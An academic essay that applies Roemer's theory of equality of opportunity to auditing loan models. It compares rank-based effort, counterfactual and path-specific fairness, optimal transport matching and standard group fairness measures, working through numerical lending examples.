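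Even when luck can be observed, theorists disagree about how to treat it. The economist Marc Fleurbaey holds people responsible for the decision to gamble but not for the result, and would give everyone with the same appetite for risk the average winnings of that group. Our fisherman would then receive the average income of people who take similar risks, however bad his own season was. Roemer and Trannoy object that this removes the point of gambling, because once nobody bears any risk, everyone will choose the gamble with the highest average payout.

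An auditor who infers effort from results also has to choose those results carefully. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so all the approved applicants in a type get the same rank. The lender's score would separate them, but then anything that raises the score would count as effort. If the model gave extra points for even house numbers, people at number 12 would appear to have tried harder than people at number 11. It's safer to rank people on something the model doesn't produce, such as schooling or savings.

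### Barry's objection

Roemer attributes to the British political philosopher Brian Barry the view that effort deserves its full reward even when a person's background encouraged it. On that view, there is no need to rank effort among people in like circumstances. *Inequality of Opportunities in Health and the Principle of Natural Reward* (Bricard, Jusot and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the dispute with the sons of smokers. Roemer holds a smoker's son less responsible for smoking than a non-smoker's son, while Barry holds both equally responsible.

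Barry has a point about Jack, who really did spend more hours at his desk than Jill and gets no extra credit for them. Most of the Americans in Andre's experiments would probably agree with Barry, since they made no allowance for workers discouraged by low pay. But Barry's distinction seems odd. He would presumably call it bad luck if a father's smoke damaged his son's lungs, but he would hold the son responsible if the father's example taught him to smoke and smoking did the same damage.

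Florence Jusot, Sandy Tubeuf and Alain Trannoy first compared the two views on French health data. They found that circumstances accounted for about 46% of observed health inequality on either view and concluded that the philosophical choice between them made no empirical difference in France.

Together with Damien Bricard, they then extended the comparison to 20,946 people aged 50 to 80 in 13 European countries. The outcome was whether people rated their own health as good or better. The circumstances included the main earner's occupation, the number of books at home and whether the parents smoked, and the measures of effort were smoking, obesity and inactivity. To apply Barry's view, they used these habits as reported. To apply Roemer's, they predicted each habit from people's circumstances and used only the difference between the actual habit and the prediction. Suppose, for illustration,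 that 40% of people whose parents smoked are smokers themselves, compared with 20% of other people. A smoker whose parents smoked then differs from the prediction by 0.6, and one whose parents didn't smoke differs by 0.8. Like Roemer's ranks, this method compares people with others in like circumstances, but it uses differences from an average.

The estimated effect of each habit on health is identical in the two versions. Only the effect of circumstances changes:

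$$\text{Roemer's effect} = \text{Barry's effect} + (\text{circumstance on habit}) \times (\text{habit on health})$$

For example, people whose family's main earner was a manager or professional were more likely to report good health than those whose family's main earner did unskilled work. The gap was 5.4 percentage points under Barry's version and 6.1 points under Roemer's.

On Barry's view, circumstances accounted for 49.2% of the inequality due to circumstances and effort across Europe, and on Roemer's they accounted for 57.4%, about a sixth more. The relative increase was less than 4%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in Sweden and Switzerland. It was largest in Belgium, at 19.5%, from 31.1% to 37.2%. The choice of theory therefore matters most where upbringing strongly affects habits.

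These percentages, however, describe only the roughly 8% of the total variance in people's health that the recorded circumstances and habits account for together. Most of the rest is unexplained. Bricard and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a separate source of inequality. Under Roemer's shortcut of reading effort from results, nearly all of it would count as effort, and the share due to circumstances would drop from 57% to about 4%. How an auditor classifies the unexplained part can therefore matter far more than whether they side with Barry or Roemer.

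A small average difference can still decide an individual case. If Dana's lender counts schooling without adjusting for circumstances, as Barry would, it treats her fairly, because anyone with her schooling and income gets the same score. Roemer would compare her with the person at the same rank in the favored group, who scores 53 and gets the loan.

### Comparing ranks from different groups

Ranking people within types also requires a comparison between types, which Arif Khan and colleagues call an apples and oranges problem. They argue that an employer can identify the best candidate of each type but has no guidance on which to hire, so the method doesn't provide a complete ranking. I think this is partly mistaken, because percentiles can be compared across types. A candidate at the 90th percentile of one type ranks above a candidate at the 80th percentile of another, and candidates at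 the same percentile tie. Arif Khan and colleagues themselves suggest that universities could rank applicants among people in similar circumstances and admit the top of each group. But equal percentiles don't establish that tied candidates would do the job equally well, or even that they tried equally hard.

Mathias Risse and Susan Hurley examined Roemer's account of responsibility in 2002, Hurley in *Roemer on Responsibility and Equality*. Jenkins has since developed the worry about comparing effort across types. He describes two students at the same low percentile of their types, one at a school in a poor area with few jobs and the other at a top private school. Roemer's measure assigns them the same low level of effort. Jenkins argues that injustice affects which opportunities people can see, so the two students may be doing very different things when they fail to try. He grants that a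 researcher who could measure such experiences could add them to the circumstances. But he doubts that a person's ability to cope with injustice should count as a circumstance, since it may be part of who they are.

Another difficulty is that effort can vary more widely in one type than in another. Suppose effort in the disadvantaged type ran only from 0.25 to 0.45, perhaps because the local school doesn't admit anyone over 16. Moving from the bottom of that type to the top would take 0.2 units more effort, compared with a whole unit in the advantaged type, but both moves would produce the same change in rank. Ranks also wouldn't change if everyone in Dana's type worked harder by staying in school for another year. Roemer would have to accept this, because he regards the whole distribution as a circumstance.

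Roemer's general reply to philosophers is that they hold social science to the standard of an ideal theory. He says they enjoy inventing cases in which the method attributes to lack of effort a result that a missing circumstance caused. But policy makers need to get things approximately right, and every model leaves something out, including the models philosophers use. This is a fair answer to complaints about missing circumstances, since better data can at least reduce how many are missing. It doesn't help much with the width of the distributions, because a longer list of circumstances wouldn't tell us how to compare a narrow range with a wide one.

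### How much reward effort deserves

Even if ranks measured effort perfectly, the auditor would still need to know how much better off people who tried harder should be. Fleurbaey's work shows that this is difficult because the two principles he combines can conflict, though each sounds reasonable. The principle of compensation is that people who are equally responsible should end up equally well off, and the principle of reward is that the state should distribute resources without regard to what people are responsible for.

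Suppose a unit of effort earns 1,000 dollars for disadvantaged people and 3,000 for advantaged people. Each type has one member who supplies one unit and one who supplies two, so the disadvantaged members earn 1,000 and 2,000, and the advantaged members earn 3,000 and 6,000. To equalize the incomes of the two people who supplied one unit, the state must give the disadvantaged person 2,000 more than the advantaged person. For the two who supplied two units, the difference must be 4,000. But a state that ignores effort has to give both members of a type the same amount, so it can't equalize incomes at both levels of effort.

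Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet therefore weaken the principles. One of their proposals, conditional equality, compensates fully at a chosen reference level of effort. With one unit as the reference, everyone in the disadvantaged type gets 2,000 dollars more, and the harder-working disadvantaged person stays 2,000 behind. Another proposal equalizes the hypothetical grants that would leave each person as well off as they are now if they had the circumstances of the worst-off type. If the state only moves money among these four people, the two who supplied one unit each end up with 2,500 dollars and the two who supplied two units each end up with 3,500. Extra effort then earns everyone the disadvantaged rate of 1,000 per unit, but the state has to take more from the advantaged person who worked harder.

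Roemer's rule also achieves full compensation here, but it doesn't determine how much to reward effort. The four people have 12,000 dollars between them. Paying 2,500 for one unit of effort and 3,500 for two gives an average of 3,000, but so does paying 1,000 and 5,000, or paying everybody 3,000. If transfers don't affect how hard people work, the rule ranks all three equally.

Roemer (2012), in *On Several Approaches to Equality of Opportunity*, accepts that we don't know the ethically correct rewards to effort. He proposes to generalize his rule and let a separate theory limit how much inequality is acceptable. With Trannoy, he gives a family of such rules. If θ(p) is the worst result at rank p in any type, the planner maximizes

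$$\left(\int_0^1 \theta(p)^{s}\,dp\right)^{1/s}, \qquad s\le 1,\ s\neq 0$$

Setting s to 1 gives the original rule, and lower values penalize inequality between ranks more heavily. At −1, the incomes of 1,000 and 5,000 count as 1,667, the incomes of 2,500 and 3,500 count as 2,917, and equal incomes of 3,000 count as 3,000. As s falls toward minus infinity, the rule approaches one that allows no reward for effort.

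The idea of equal opportunity does not determine s. Roemer and Trannoy dismiss Aristotle's answer, that reward should be proportional to effort, because it depends on the units used to measure reward and effort. They are more sympathetic to Cohen's suggestion that large inequalities should be reduced, even when equal opportunity allows them, because they can damage the sense of community. They also doubt that Fleurbaey's principle of reward is as neutral as it looks. In some cases it means accepting whatever a market produces from equal starting wealth, and markets depend on property rights that the state enforces.

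In *Equal Opportunity, Reward and Respect for Preferences* (2012), a reply to Roemer, Fleurbaey defends respect for people's own preferences as a guide to reward, but also raises the concern that such rules may be too harsh on people who make poor use of their opportunities. Dana might share that concern, because a rule that fully corrected for her upbringing could still penalize her heavily for quitting college.

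This means a lender can treat the types equally under very different policies. It could approve the top third of each type, or hold a lottery that gives every applicant a one-in-three chance. In both cases, people at the same rank have the same chance of a loan whatever their circumstances. The lender will prefer whichever policy brings in borrowers who repay, but that reason is commercial and doesn't come from Roemer's theory.

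## Sorting a model's inputs in a counterfactual audit

A lender's model usually uses schooling, income, savings and perhaps dozens of other inputs, rather than one feature that an auditor can turn into a rank. Circumstances partly shape most of these inputs. A counterfactual audit changes a circumstance in the causal model and recalculates the decision, so the auditor must decide which inputs may change with it and which stay fixed. This choice determines the verdict for Dana, whose score rises from 47 to 53 if her schooling and income change with her group, but stays at 47 if the auditor holds them fixed.

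### Exempting features and routes

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature a *resolving variable* if the protected attribute influences it in a way that "we accept as non-discriminatory". A model exhibits unresolved discrimination if any path in the causal diagram leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

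Their example is admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. If department choice is a resolving variable, women have no complaint. But if schools had steered girls away from the subjects with more places, women could reasonably reject that label, and the definition gives no rule to settle the dispute.

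Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after the auditor has picked the resolving variables, two different causal diagrams can produce identical records, with unresolved discrimination in only one of them. Better statistics therefore can't always establish whether there is unresolved discrimination.

Path-specific fairness lets the auditor exempt single routes instead of whole features. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, summarize this approach, which they credit to Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa and others: the attribute's effect along every unacceptable route must be zero. In Dana's equations, schooling raises the score directly and also through income. To test only the income route, the auditor keeps her schooling at 13 where the score uses it, but enters 15 in the income equation. Her score is then 13 + 38 = 51. The four possible exemptions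 give these results:

| Routes the auditor exempts | Dana's score in the favored group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 + 38 = 53 | Approved, so the model fails |
| Schooling → score | 13 + 38 = 51 | Approved, so the model fails |
| Schooling → income → score | 15 + 34 = 49 | Rejected, so the model passes |
| Both | 13 + 34 = 47 | Rejected, so the model passes |

Dana would choose one of the first two rows and the lender one of the last two.

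Lawyers call some of these exemptions "business necessity". Under the disparate impact doctrine, as the survey *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains, the law may allow a feature that correlates with a protected attribute because it is relevant to the business. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a *business-necessity set*, a list of the routes that the auditor exempts. They require an exempt route to have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome. If two more years of schooling raise the chance of repayment by three percentage points, the model may raise its prediction by three points, but not by six.

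They write that the set is "usually fixed through societal consensus and legal requirements", so the auditor depends on others to decide it. Their own work shows how much an audit's result depends on that decision. They analyzed COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending, and imagined a court that did not exempt the effect of race through criminal records and charges. That effect was 7.7 percentage points, so the predictions failed. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) return to the same county, imagine a court that does exempt this route, and find no concerning violation along it in the scores. The direct effect of race on the predictions failed under both courts.

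Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) continue this pattern in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, where they remove unwanted causal effects from stories that language models write about people. In their running example, an analyst removes the direct effect of sex on employment and salary but allows effects that pass through education. In a test on synthetic data, exempting education left a larger salary gap than removing every effect. They acknowledge that such exemptions involve "substantive judgments".

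They also point out that an analyst who exempts a feature should normally exempt any earlier feature that the attribute affects and that influences the exempted one. Otherwise, the data and the diagram may not be enough to separate the permitted effects from the rest. Exempting Dana's income but not her schooling breaks this condition. The table can include that row only because her equations are fully specified, which is never true of a real lender's.

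### Using the rank in place of the feature

An auditor who exempts a feature accepts all of it, including the part that circumstances produced. Under Roemer's theory, the auditor can't take a feature shaped by circumstances at face value, but can use a person's rank on it within their type (the people who share their circumstances), because Roemer attributes the gap between types to circumstance. The auditor then needs only a list of circumstances and doesn't have to decide whether schooling in general is acceptable.

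Under certain conditions, this also achieves counterfactual fairness. Suppose that a feature X depends on circumstances C and a background term U, so that X = f(C, U), and that:

1. within every type, X rises strictly with U;
2. U is independent of C, so it has the same distribution in every type;
3. U is uniform between 0 and 1.

Take someone of type t whose background term is u. Their rank is the share of their type with the same X or less:

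$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr(X \le f(t,u) \mid C=t) &= \Pr(f(t,U) \le f(t,u) \mid C=t)\\
&= \Pr(U \le u \mid C=t)\\
&= \Pr(U \le u) = u
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line substitutes the equation for X. The second line follows because X rises with U, so people with less X are exactly those with less U. The third follows from independence and then uniformity. The person's rank therefore equals their background term.

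A counterfactual audit changes the person's type to t′ and holds u fixed. The feature becomes f(t′, u), and the same calculation within type t′ again gives a rank of u. A decision that depends only on rank stays the same, so it is counterfactually fair with respect to every circumstance on the list.

The third condition costs nothing, because anyone can convert a continuous background term into percentiles. The argument rests on the other two.

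Roemer's theory adds influences such as parental income to the list of circumstances, C, and so takes them out of U. It also interprets U as effort, which gives the lender a moral reason to act on it. In a causal model, though, U is only what the equations leave unexplained, which could be diligence, luck or an illness in the final year of school.

The theory doesn't help anyone find U. Silva points out that a statistician can always write a continuous feature as a function of the group and a uniform term made from ranks. He calls such a term "an arbitrary mathematical construct", and it provides no information about causes on its own. It is the U of the derivation only if people would have kept their ranks in another type and the term contains no circumstances the auditor failed to measure.

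### One cutoff under four tests

Roemer's two uniform distributions show how far the tests can disagree. The feature is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in the advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in the disadvantaged type. If the model approves everyone at 1.2 or above, it approves 80% of advantaged applicants and 5% of disadvantaged ones.

The model passes an attribute-swap test because it never uses an applicant's type. It also passes if the auditor declares the feature a resolving variable, since the only path from type to decision goes through that feature.

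The model fails counterfactual fairness. If X is 1 + U in the advantaged type and 0.25 + U in the disadvantaged type, changing a disadvantaged person's type adds 0.75 to their X. An applicant at 1.0, whom the model rejects, would have had 1.75 and received a loan. The change would also have given a loan to every other disadvantaged applicant from 0.45 up to 1.2, a range that contains 750 people out of 1,000. The model also fails the rank rule, because an advantaged applicant must reach only the 20th percentile of their type and a disadvantaged one the 95th.

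Suppose the lender instead uses a cutoff of 1.575 for the advantaged type and 0.825 for the disadvantaged type. Each cutoff is the 57.5th percentile for its type, so the lender approves 425 people from each type, or 42.5%, and still makes 850 loans. This policy satisfies counterfactual fairness and the rank rule, but it fails the two tests that the single cutoff passed. A disadvantaged applicant with a feature of 1.0 is approved, but would be rejected if only the type recorded on the file were changed. Type also affects the decision directly, along a path that no resolving variable blocks.

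An auditor who uses only swap tests would therefore approve the first policy and reject the second. The law may do the same where it bans separate cutoffs for different groups. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a model that can't use the attribute generally can't remove its unacceptable influence without also losing some of the influence the auditor has accepted.

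Even an auditor who exempts the feature might object to the single cutoff. Suppose the chance of repayment is 50% plus 20 percentage points for each unit of the feature. Average repayment would then be 80% in the advantaged type and 65% in the disadvantaged type. The cutoff would produce a 75-point gap in approvals from this 15-point gap in repayment.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a starker example in *Mind the Gap*. A company that has been hiring 49% of women and 51% of men trains a model to score applicants by these rates. It then hires everyone who scores at least 50%, which means all of the men and none of the women. They distinguish a *weak* business necessity exemption, which lets a score reflect a real difference in outcomes but doesn't let the cutoff enlarge it, from a *strong* one, which allows both. The cutoff of 1.2 fails the weak version by 60 points but passes the strong one, so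 the auditor again needs someone to decide which version applies.

### Matching applicants across types

Some researchers have arrived at something close to Roemer's ranking without setting out to apply his theory. They wanted counterfactuals that didn't require a full causal model, so they used optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another while moving everything as short a distance as possible. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) builds on a 2020 proposal by Black and colleagues to use these matches as counterfactuals. When there is only one feature and the auditor measures distance by its square, the best match pairs people with equal ranks, so an applicant at 1.0 in the disadvantaged type gets a counterpart at 1.75.

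De Lara and colleagues prove that the match agrees with the causal answer in some cases. The main one is a linear model, like Dana's, in which the attribute shifts the features by a fixed amount and nothing else influences both the attribute and the features. They compared the two methods on the American law-school data and found broadly similar results, but the linear causal model gave some students a grade average above the maximum of 4.0. Optimal transport avoids this because it matches people to grades that exist in the other group.

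When one feature affects another, ranking each of them separately isn't enough. Okanović and colleagues use a method that adjusts features in causal order and preserves each person's rank among people in their group with the same values for the earlier features. For Dana, the method would first find the schooling at her rank in the favored group, which is 15 years. It would then take her income rank among people in her group with 13 years of schooling and find the income at that rank among people in the favored group with 15 years. If the background terms have the same spread in both groups, that income is 38,000 dollars, as in the original equations.

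In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use ranks to correct a model that someone else has trained. In their example, a school predicts students' grades. They assume that each student has a hidden trait V, which is uniformly distributed and independent of gender, and that coursework depends on V, gender and random disturbances. They rank each student's predicted grade among students of the same gender with the same V, then replace the predicted grade with the average, across genders, of the predicted grades at that rank. They prove that this is the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction in their setting.

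The same idea, without conditioning on V, explains the two cutoffs. At rank p, the feature is 1 + p in the advantaged type and 0.25 + p in the disadvantaged type, so the average is 0.625 + p. If the lender replaces each person's feature with the average for their rank and keeps the old cutoff of 1.2, it approves anyone with p of at least 0.575. This means an original feature of at least 1.575 in the advantaged type and at least 0.825 in the disadvantaged type.

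Generali Lince and colleagues describe V as the student's "intrinsic ability". A prediction that rises with V is counterfactually fair with respect to gender whether V is inborn talent or diligence. Roemer would accept rewarding diligence but object to rewarding inborn talent, which he treats as a circumstance because it is an accident of birth.

The method also assumes that someone already knows how to work out V from a student's records. If so, the guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of students. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as much data, and more data wouldn't help if V were the wrong trait.

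### Where rank and counterfactual come apart

Silva shows how the link can fail even with a single normally distributed feature. He assumes that the values a person would have in each of two groups are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If schooling has the same spread in Dana's two groups, her expected schooling in the favored group is 14 + ρ years, and the records fit every value of ρ equally well.

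A feature can also rise with U in one type and fall with it in another. Suppose U is caution. Cautious teenagers from poor families leave school early to earn money, while those from rich families stay for the qualification. In the cutoff example, X would be 1.25 − U in the disadvantaged type and 1 + U in the advantaged type, which produces the same two distributions as before. But a disadvantaged applicant with an X of 1.0 now has a U of 0.25. In the advantaged type, the same person would have had an X of 1.25, which is the 25th percentile. With its paired cutoffs, the lender approves this person but would have rejected them in the advantaged type. The policy still treats applicants of equal rank equally, but it is no longer counterfactually fair.

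With several features, there may be no obvious rank to preserve. De Lara and colleagues ask what Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, would have been like as a woman. Optimal transport gives 177 cm and 59 kg. They warn that preserving each man's height and weight ranks separately would produce women who don't resemble the real population, because height and weight vary together.

Optimal transport can also give the wrong counterfactual. In one of their examples, changing the attribute from 0 to 1 leaves feature x₁ unchanged and adds x₁² to feature x₂. Someone at (1, 3) should therefore move to (1, 4), and someone at (2, 3) to (2, 7). No optimal match under squared distance can produce this mapping, because in such a match the effect of x₁ on the new x₂ must equal the effect of x₂ on the new x₁. Here the first effect is 2x₁ and the second is zero. An auditor without the causal equations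 wouldn't know that the match was wrong.

Yes-or-no features raise a different problem because they don't show a person's exact rank within their type. Suppose that 60% of the advantaged type and 20% of the disadvantaged type have a degree. The people without one are the bottom 40% of the advantaged type and the bottom 80% of the disadvantaged type. If people keep their ranks, half of the disadvantaged non-graduates would have graduated in the other type, but we can't tell from the records whether Dana is one of them. De Lara and colleagues allow for this by giving each person several possible counterparts, each with a probability. That may be enough to judge a policy, though Dana would learn little about her own case.

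Finally, the people who apply may not be typical of their type. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a disability halves the time someone can study. Anyone who has it and still applies to law school with good grades is probably exceptional, but Fawkes et al. worry that a counterfactually fair model would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a well-built model need not do this. If the disability can only lower grades, a disabled applicant would have done at least as well without it. So when two applicants have equal grades, a predictor that takes account of their possible grades both with and without the disability will score the disabled applicant at least as high.

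The same problem affects ranks. If only the top half of the disadvantaged type applies, someone at 1.0 is at the 75th percentile of the type but only the 50th percentile of its applicants. A lender that ranked applicants only against other applicants of their type would match this person with an advantaged applicant at 1.5 instead of 1.75. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs data on people who never applied.

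### Whether race can change in a model

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, and separately Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, doubt that an auditor can meaningfully change a person's race or sex in a causal model and see what follows. On this view, race consists partly of how schools, employers and neighbors treat its members, so the auditor can't change a person's race and then calculate that treatment as an effect.

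Kilbertus and colleagues also find such changes hard to conceptualize, and they suggest working with proxies such as names, appearance or the language people speak at home. An auditor can at least say what it means to change a name. But changing the name on Dana's form wouldn't remove the two-year gap in schooling between her group and the favored one.

Silva is less patient with the objection, which he calls an "old favorite zombie". Race has many aspects, and perhaps no single intervention could control all of them, but he denies that this stops us from talking about any meaningful aspect of race as a cause. That seems right about the funding of segregated schools, for example, which governments have changed. But this doesn't show that "Dana, but of another race" describes a definite person.

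Roemer's rule compares Dana with people at her rank in another type, who exist and whose loan decisions are on file. She is no more responsible for poor schooling if it is part of what it means to belong to her group than if it is an effect of belonging to it. The auditor still needs a causal account of how the listed circumstances produce disadvantage, but can explain the effects of schools and family income without imagining Dana as someone else. However, the auditor cannot determine what would have happened to Dana if she had belonged to another group.

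### Why equal approval rates aren't enough

The paired cutoffs approve 42.5% of each type, so this method may look like an indirect way to reach demographic parity, the requirement that a model approve every group at the same rate. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter claimed in 2023 that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent, and Silva's paper is a reply to that claim.

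He accepts half of the claim. In the simplest causal models, where nothing else influences both the attribute and the features, a counterfactually fair model approves every group at the same rate. This can fail in other models. If one group happens to be younger for reasons unrelated to the attribute, a lender that uses age can be counterfactually fair and still approve the groups at different rates.

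The other half is wrong, because equal rates don't determine which members of each group get the loans. Suppose the lender approves the top 42.5% of the advantaged type and the bottom 42.5% of the disadvantaged type. The rates are equal, but if people would keep their ranks on changing type, the disadvantaged applicants with the highest values are denied loans they would have received in the advantaged type. Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter, in their proof, treat a mathematical construct as a real hidden cause.

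Regulators should worry more about another result, in which De Lara and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no model with equal approval rates, some way of matching people across groups makes the model look counterfactually fair. The lender in the last example could do this by matching the top of one type with the bottom of the other. De Lara and colleagues call this a risk of "fair-washing" and say that practitioners must be able to justify the matching they use. The rank rule is one possible justification, and it rules out the lender's matching.

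Generali Lince and colleagues show that, in their setting, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity (equal rates) among people with equal V. If V is a person's rank within their type, this becomes Roemer's requirement that people at the same rank have the same chance whatever their circumstances.

### When a fair rule makes everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues argued in 2022 that causal fairness criteria can leave everyone worse off. The cutoff example shows how this could happen. Suppose people's positions in the two types are unrelated, which is Silva's case with ρ at zero. A disadvantaged applicant's counterpart could then be anywhere in the advantaged type, whatever the applicant's own value, so the applicant's chance of approval after the change is the advantaged type's average approval rate. To be counterfactually fair, the lender has to approve applicants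 by lottery, giving each of them that same chance.

With the repayment rates assumed earlier, a lottery for 850 loans would lead to about 234 defaults. The paired cutoffs would give each type just as many loans, with about 185 defaults. Both types would default less often and the lender would lose less money, yet in this causal model only the lottery is counterfactually fair. (The individuals who would have won the lottery and don't reach the cutoffs do lose out.)

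Silva can reply that counterfactual fairness was meant to restrict which predictions are acceptable, not to pick a policy by itself. He grants that a coin flip satisfies it, though the predictions are much less accurate. This reply describes the definition fairly, but it doesn't help a lender whose only acceptable option is the coin flip.

Roemer's rule gives a better answer because it maximizes the minimum outcome at each rank rather than requiring equality for its own sake. The ranking of the policies depends on how the auditor defines the objective. If the objective is getting a loan, his original rule ranks the lottery and the paired cutoffs equally. If it is getting a loan and repaying it, the disadvantaged type never does better than the advantaged type at the same rank under either policy, so the rule ranks the policies by the disadvantaged type's results. That type's average chance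 of success is 27.6% with the lottery and 30.1% with the cutoffs, so the cutoffs rank higher, and the auditor can establish this without knowing ρ.

The rule still has a cost for the lender, because the paired cutoffs produce 28 more defaults than the single cutoff of 1.2, which would produce only about 157. Moving from the single cutoff to the paired cutoffs raises the disadvantaged type's loans from 50 to 425, but it also raises that type's defaults from about 13 to about 124. Whether the disadvantaged type gains from the change therefore depends on how badly a default hurts the borrowers.

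## Scoring a whole model by type

A single figure for each policy, the disadvantaged type's chance of getting a loan and repaying it, was enough to compare the lottery with the paired cutoffs. A lender choosing among hundreds of versions of a model needs such a figure for every version. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to calculate one from Roemer's theory.

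They treat the model as Roemer's policy. They split a person's recorded features into those the person is accountable for, such as job-related education, and those that are "morally arbitrary", such as race or postal code, which serve as circumstances. In place of effort they put *effort-based utility*, which is what a person should get on the strength of the accountable features alone. (Utility here is just a number for how well a decision leaves someone.) If a is what the person actually gets and d is what they are due, the model gives them an advantage of

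$$u = a - d$$

An employee who gets a salary of $45,000 when their education and experience merit $50,000 has an advantage of −$5,000. Every real model makes mistakes, some of which help people and some of which hurt them. Equal opportunity then means that people who are due the same amount have the same chances of being helped or hurt, whatever their circumstances.

Heidari and colleagues take the split between effort and circumstance features as given. They call deciding it "entirely outside the scope of this work" and leave it to experts and the people affected. Someone must therefore classify Dana's schooling as effort or circumstance before the scoring starts.

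### What common fairness measures assume people are due

Researchers often judge a model by comparing groups on approval rates, error rates or predictive value. The table shows these comparisons for the two lending policies, based on the repayment rates assumed earlier.

| | Single cutoff, advantaged | Single cutoff, disadvantaged | Paired cutoffs, advantaged | Paired cutoffs, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
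| Approved, among all applicants | 80.0% | 5.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 82.0% | 5.7% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 72.0% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 35.5% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 82.0% | 74.5% | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Would repay, among those rejected | 72.0% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 60.8% |

Equal approval rates require the types to match on the first row. Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalized odds, require them to match on the second and third rows, and equal predictive value requires them to match on the last two. The paired cutoffs equalize approval rates and come within about five points of equal error rates, but miss equal predictive value by 15 points. The single cutoff meets none of the three standards, but its gap in predictive value is only 7.5 points, so a lender defending it would probably choose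 that measure.

Heidari and colleagues show that each measure follows from their account of equal opportunity, given an assumption about what people are due. Equal approval rates follow from assuming that everyone is due the same. That's plausible for a vote, but few lenders would accept it for a loan. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) complain that people who propose fairness measures usually point to the measures' mathematical properties and rarely explain such moral assumptions.

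Equal error rates follow if people are due whatever their true outcome merits, so that someone who would repay is due a loan and someone who would default is not. The proof is short. Let Ŷ be the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a rejection), Y the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and Z the person's type. Set a = Ŷ and d = Y. Equal opportunity then requires, for any two types z and z′, either outcome y and every level of advantage u,

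$$\Pr(\hat{Y}-Y\le u \mid Z=z,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}-Y\le u \mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

Both sides hold Y at y, so we can move it across the inequality:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}\le u+y \mid Z=z,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}\le u+y \mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

Since Ŷ is either 0 or 1, this holds at every u exactly when both types have the same chance that Ŷ = 1. The types must therefore have equal approval rates among people who would repay (y = 1) and among people who would default (y = 0). These are the two conditions for equal error rates, and the requirements are equivalent because each step also works in reverse.

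The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is hard to accept under Roemer's theory. In the lending example, disadvantaged applicants repay 15 percentage points less often because their circumstances left them with less of the feature that predicts repayment. Heidari and colleagues themselves warn that past injustice may have affected the true outcomes.

Equal predictive value reverses the roles, so that the prediction is what a person is due and the true outcome is what they get. This sounds odd for loans but makes sense in an example from Heidari and colleagues. Students on an online course get a forecast, based on how they have studied, of whether they would pass a difficult oral exam. Those who fail must wait a year to try again. If a forecast of "pass" were right less often for one racial group, its members would more often lose a year by trusting it.

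They present this measure as a form of Roemer's theory, arguing that a yes-or-no prediction puts people at only two ranks. But Roemer's ranks are percentiles within a type. Under the single cutoff, the median advantaged applicant gets a loan and the median disadvantaged applicant doesn't, though Roemer would say they had tried equally hard. The proof instead compares that advantaged applicant with the top 5% of the disadvantaged type. Its two ranks therefore match Roemer's only when the model approves the same share of each type.

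Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, accept Heidari and colleagues' reading of Roemer but reject their assignment of the other measures to Rawls, whose principle covers people's chances over a lifetime, not a single decision. They read equal predictive value as formal equality of opportunity, because it rewards the qualifications people already have. Equal error rates fit what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus", a contest in which mistakes are no more common for one group than for another. Given the problem with the ranks, their reading of predictive value seems better than Heidari and colleagues'.

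### When the measures conflict

An imperfect model can't equalize both error rates and predictive value across groups if the outcome is more common in one group than another. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a fallible grader, an example adapted from Robert Long. The grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students and gives an A to three of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims. Two-thirds of the As are correct in each group, and so are two-thirds of the Bs, so predictive value is equal. But among the students who deserved an A, 2 of the 102 Buddhists got one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims.

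Heidari and colleagues treat such conflicts as disagreements about what people are due. If a good paper is what merits an A, the grader is unfair even though the grades are equally reliable. They think at most one of the two assumptions will usually be acceptable in a given setting, so an auditor seldom has a moral reason to want both measures satisfied. This advice is useful only to an auditor who already knows which assumption is right.

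### The average of the worst-off type

For their own measure, Heidari and colleagues follow Roemer in making the worst-off as well off as possible instead of requiring exact equality. Let v^z(π, h) be the average utility of people at rank π in type z under model h. They choose the model

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \min_z\int_0^1 v^z(\pi,h)\,d\pi$$

Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 within every type, so the integral is simply the type's average utility. An auditor with n_z people of type z in the data can calculate the score as

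$$F(h)=\min_z\ \frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{i\in z}u_i$$

A model's score is the average utility of the type with the lowest average. The lender then picks the highest-scoring model among those whose prediction errors stay below a chosen limit.

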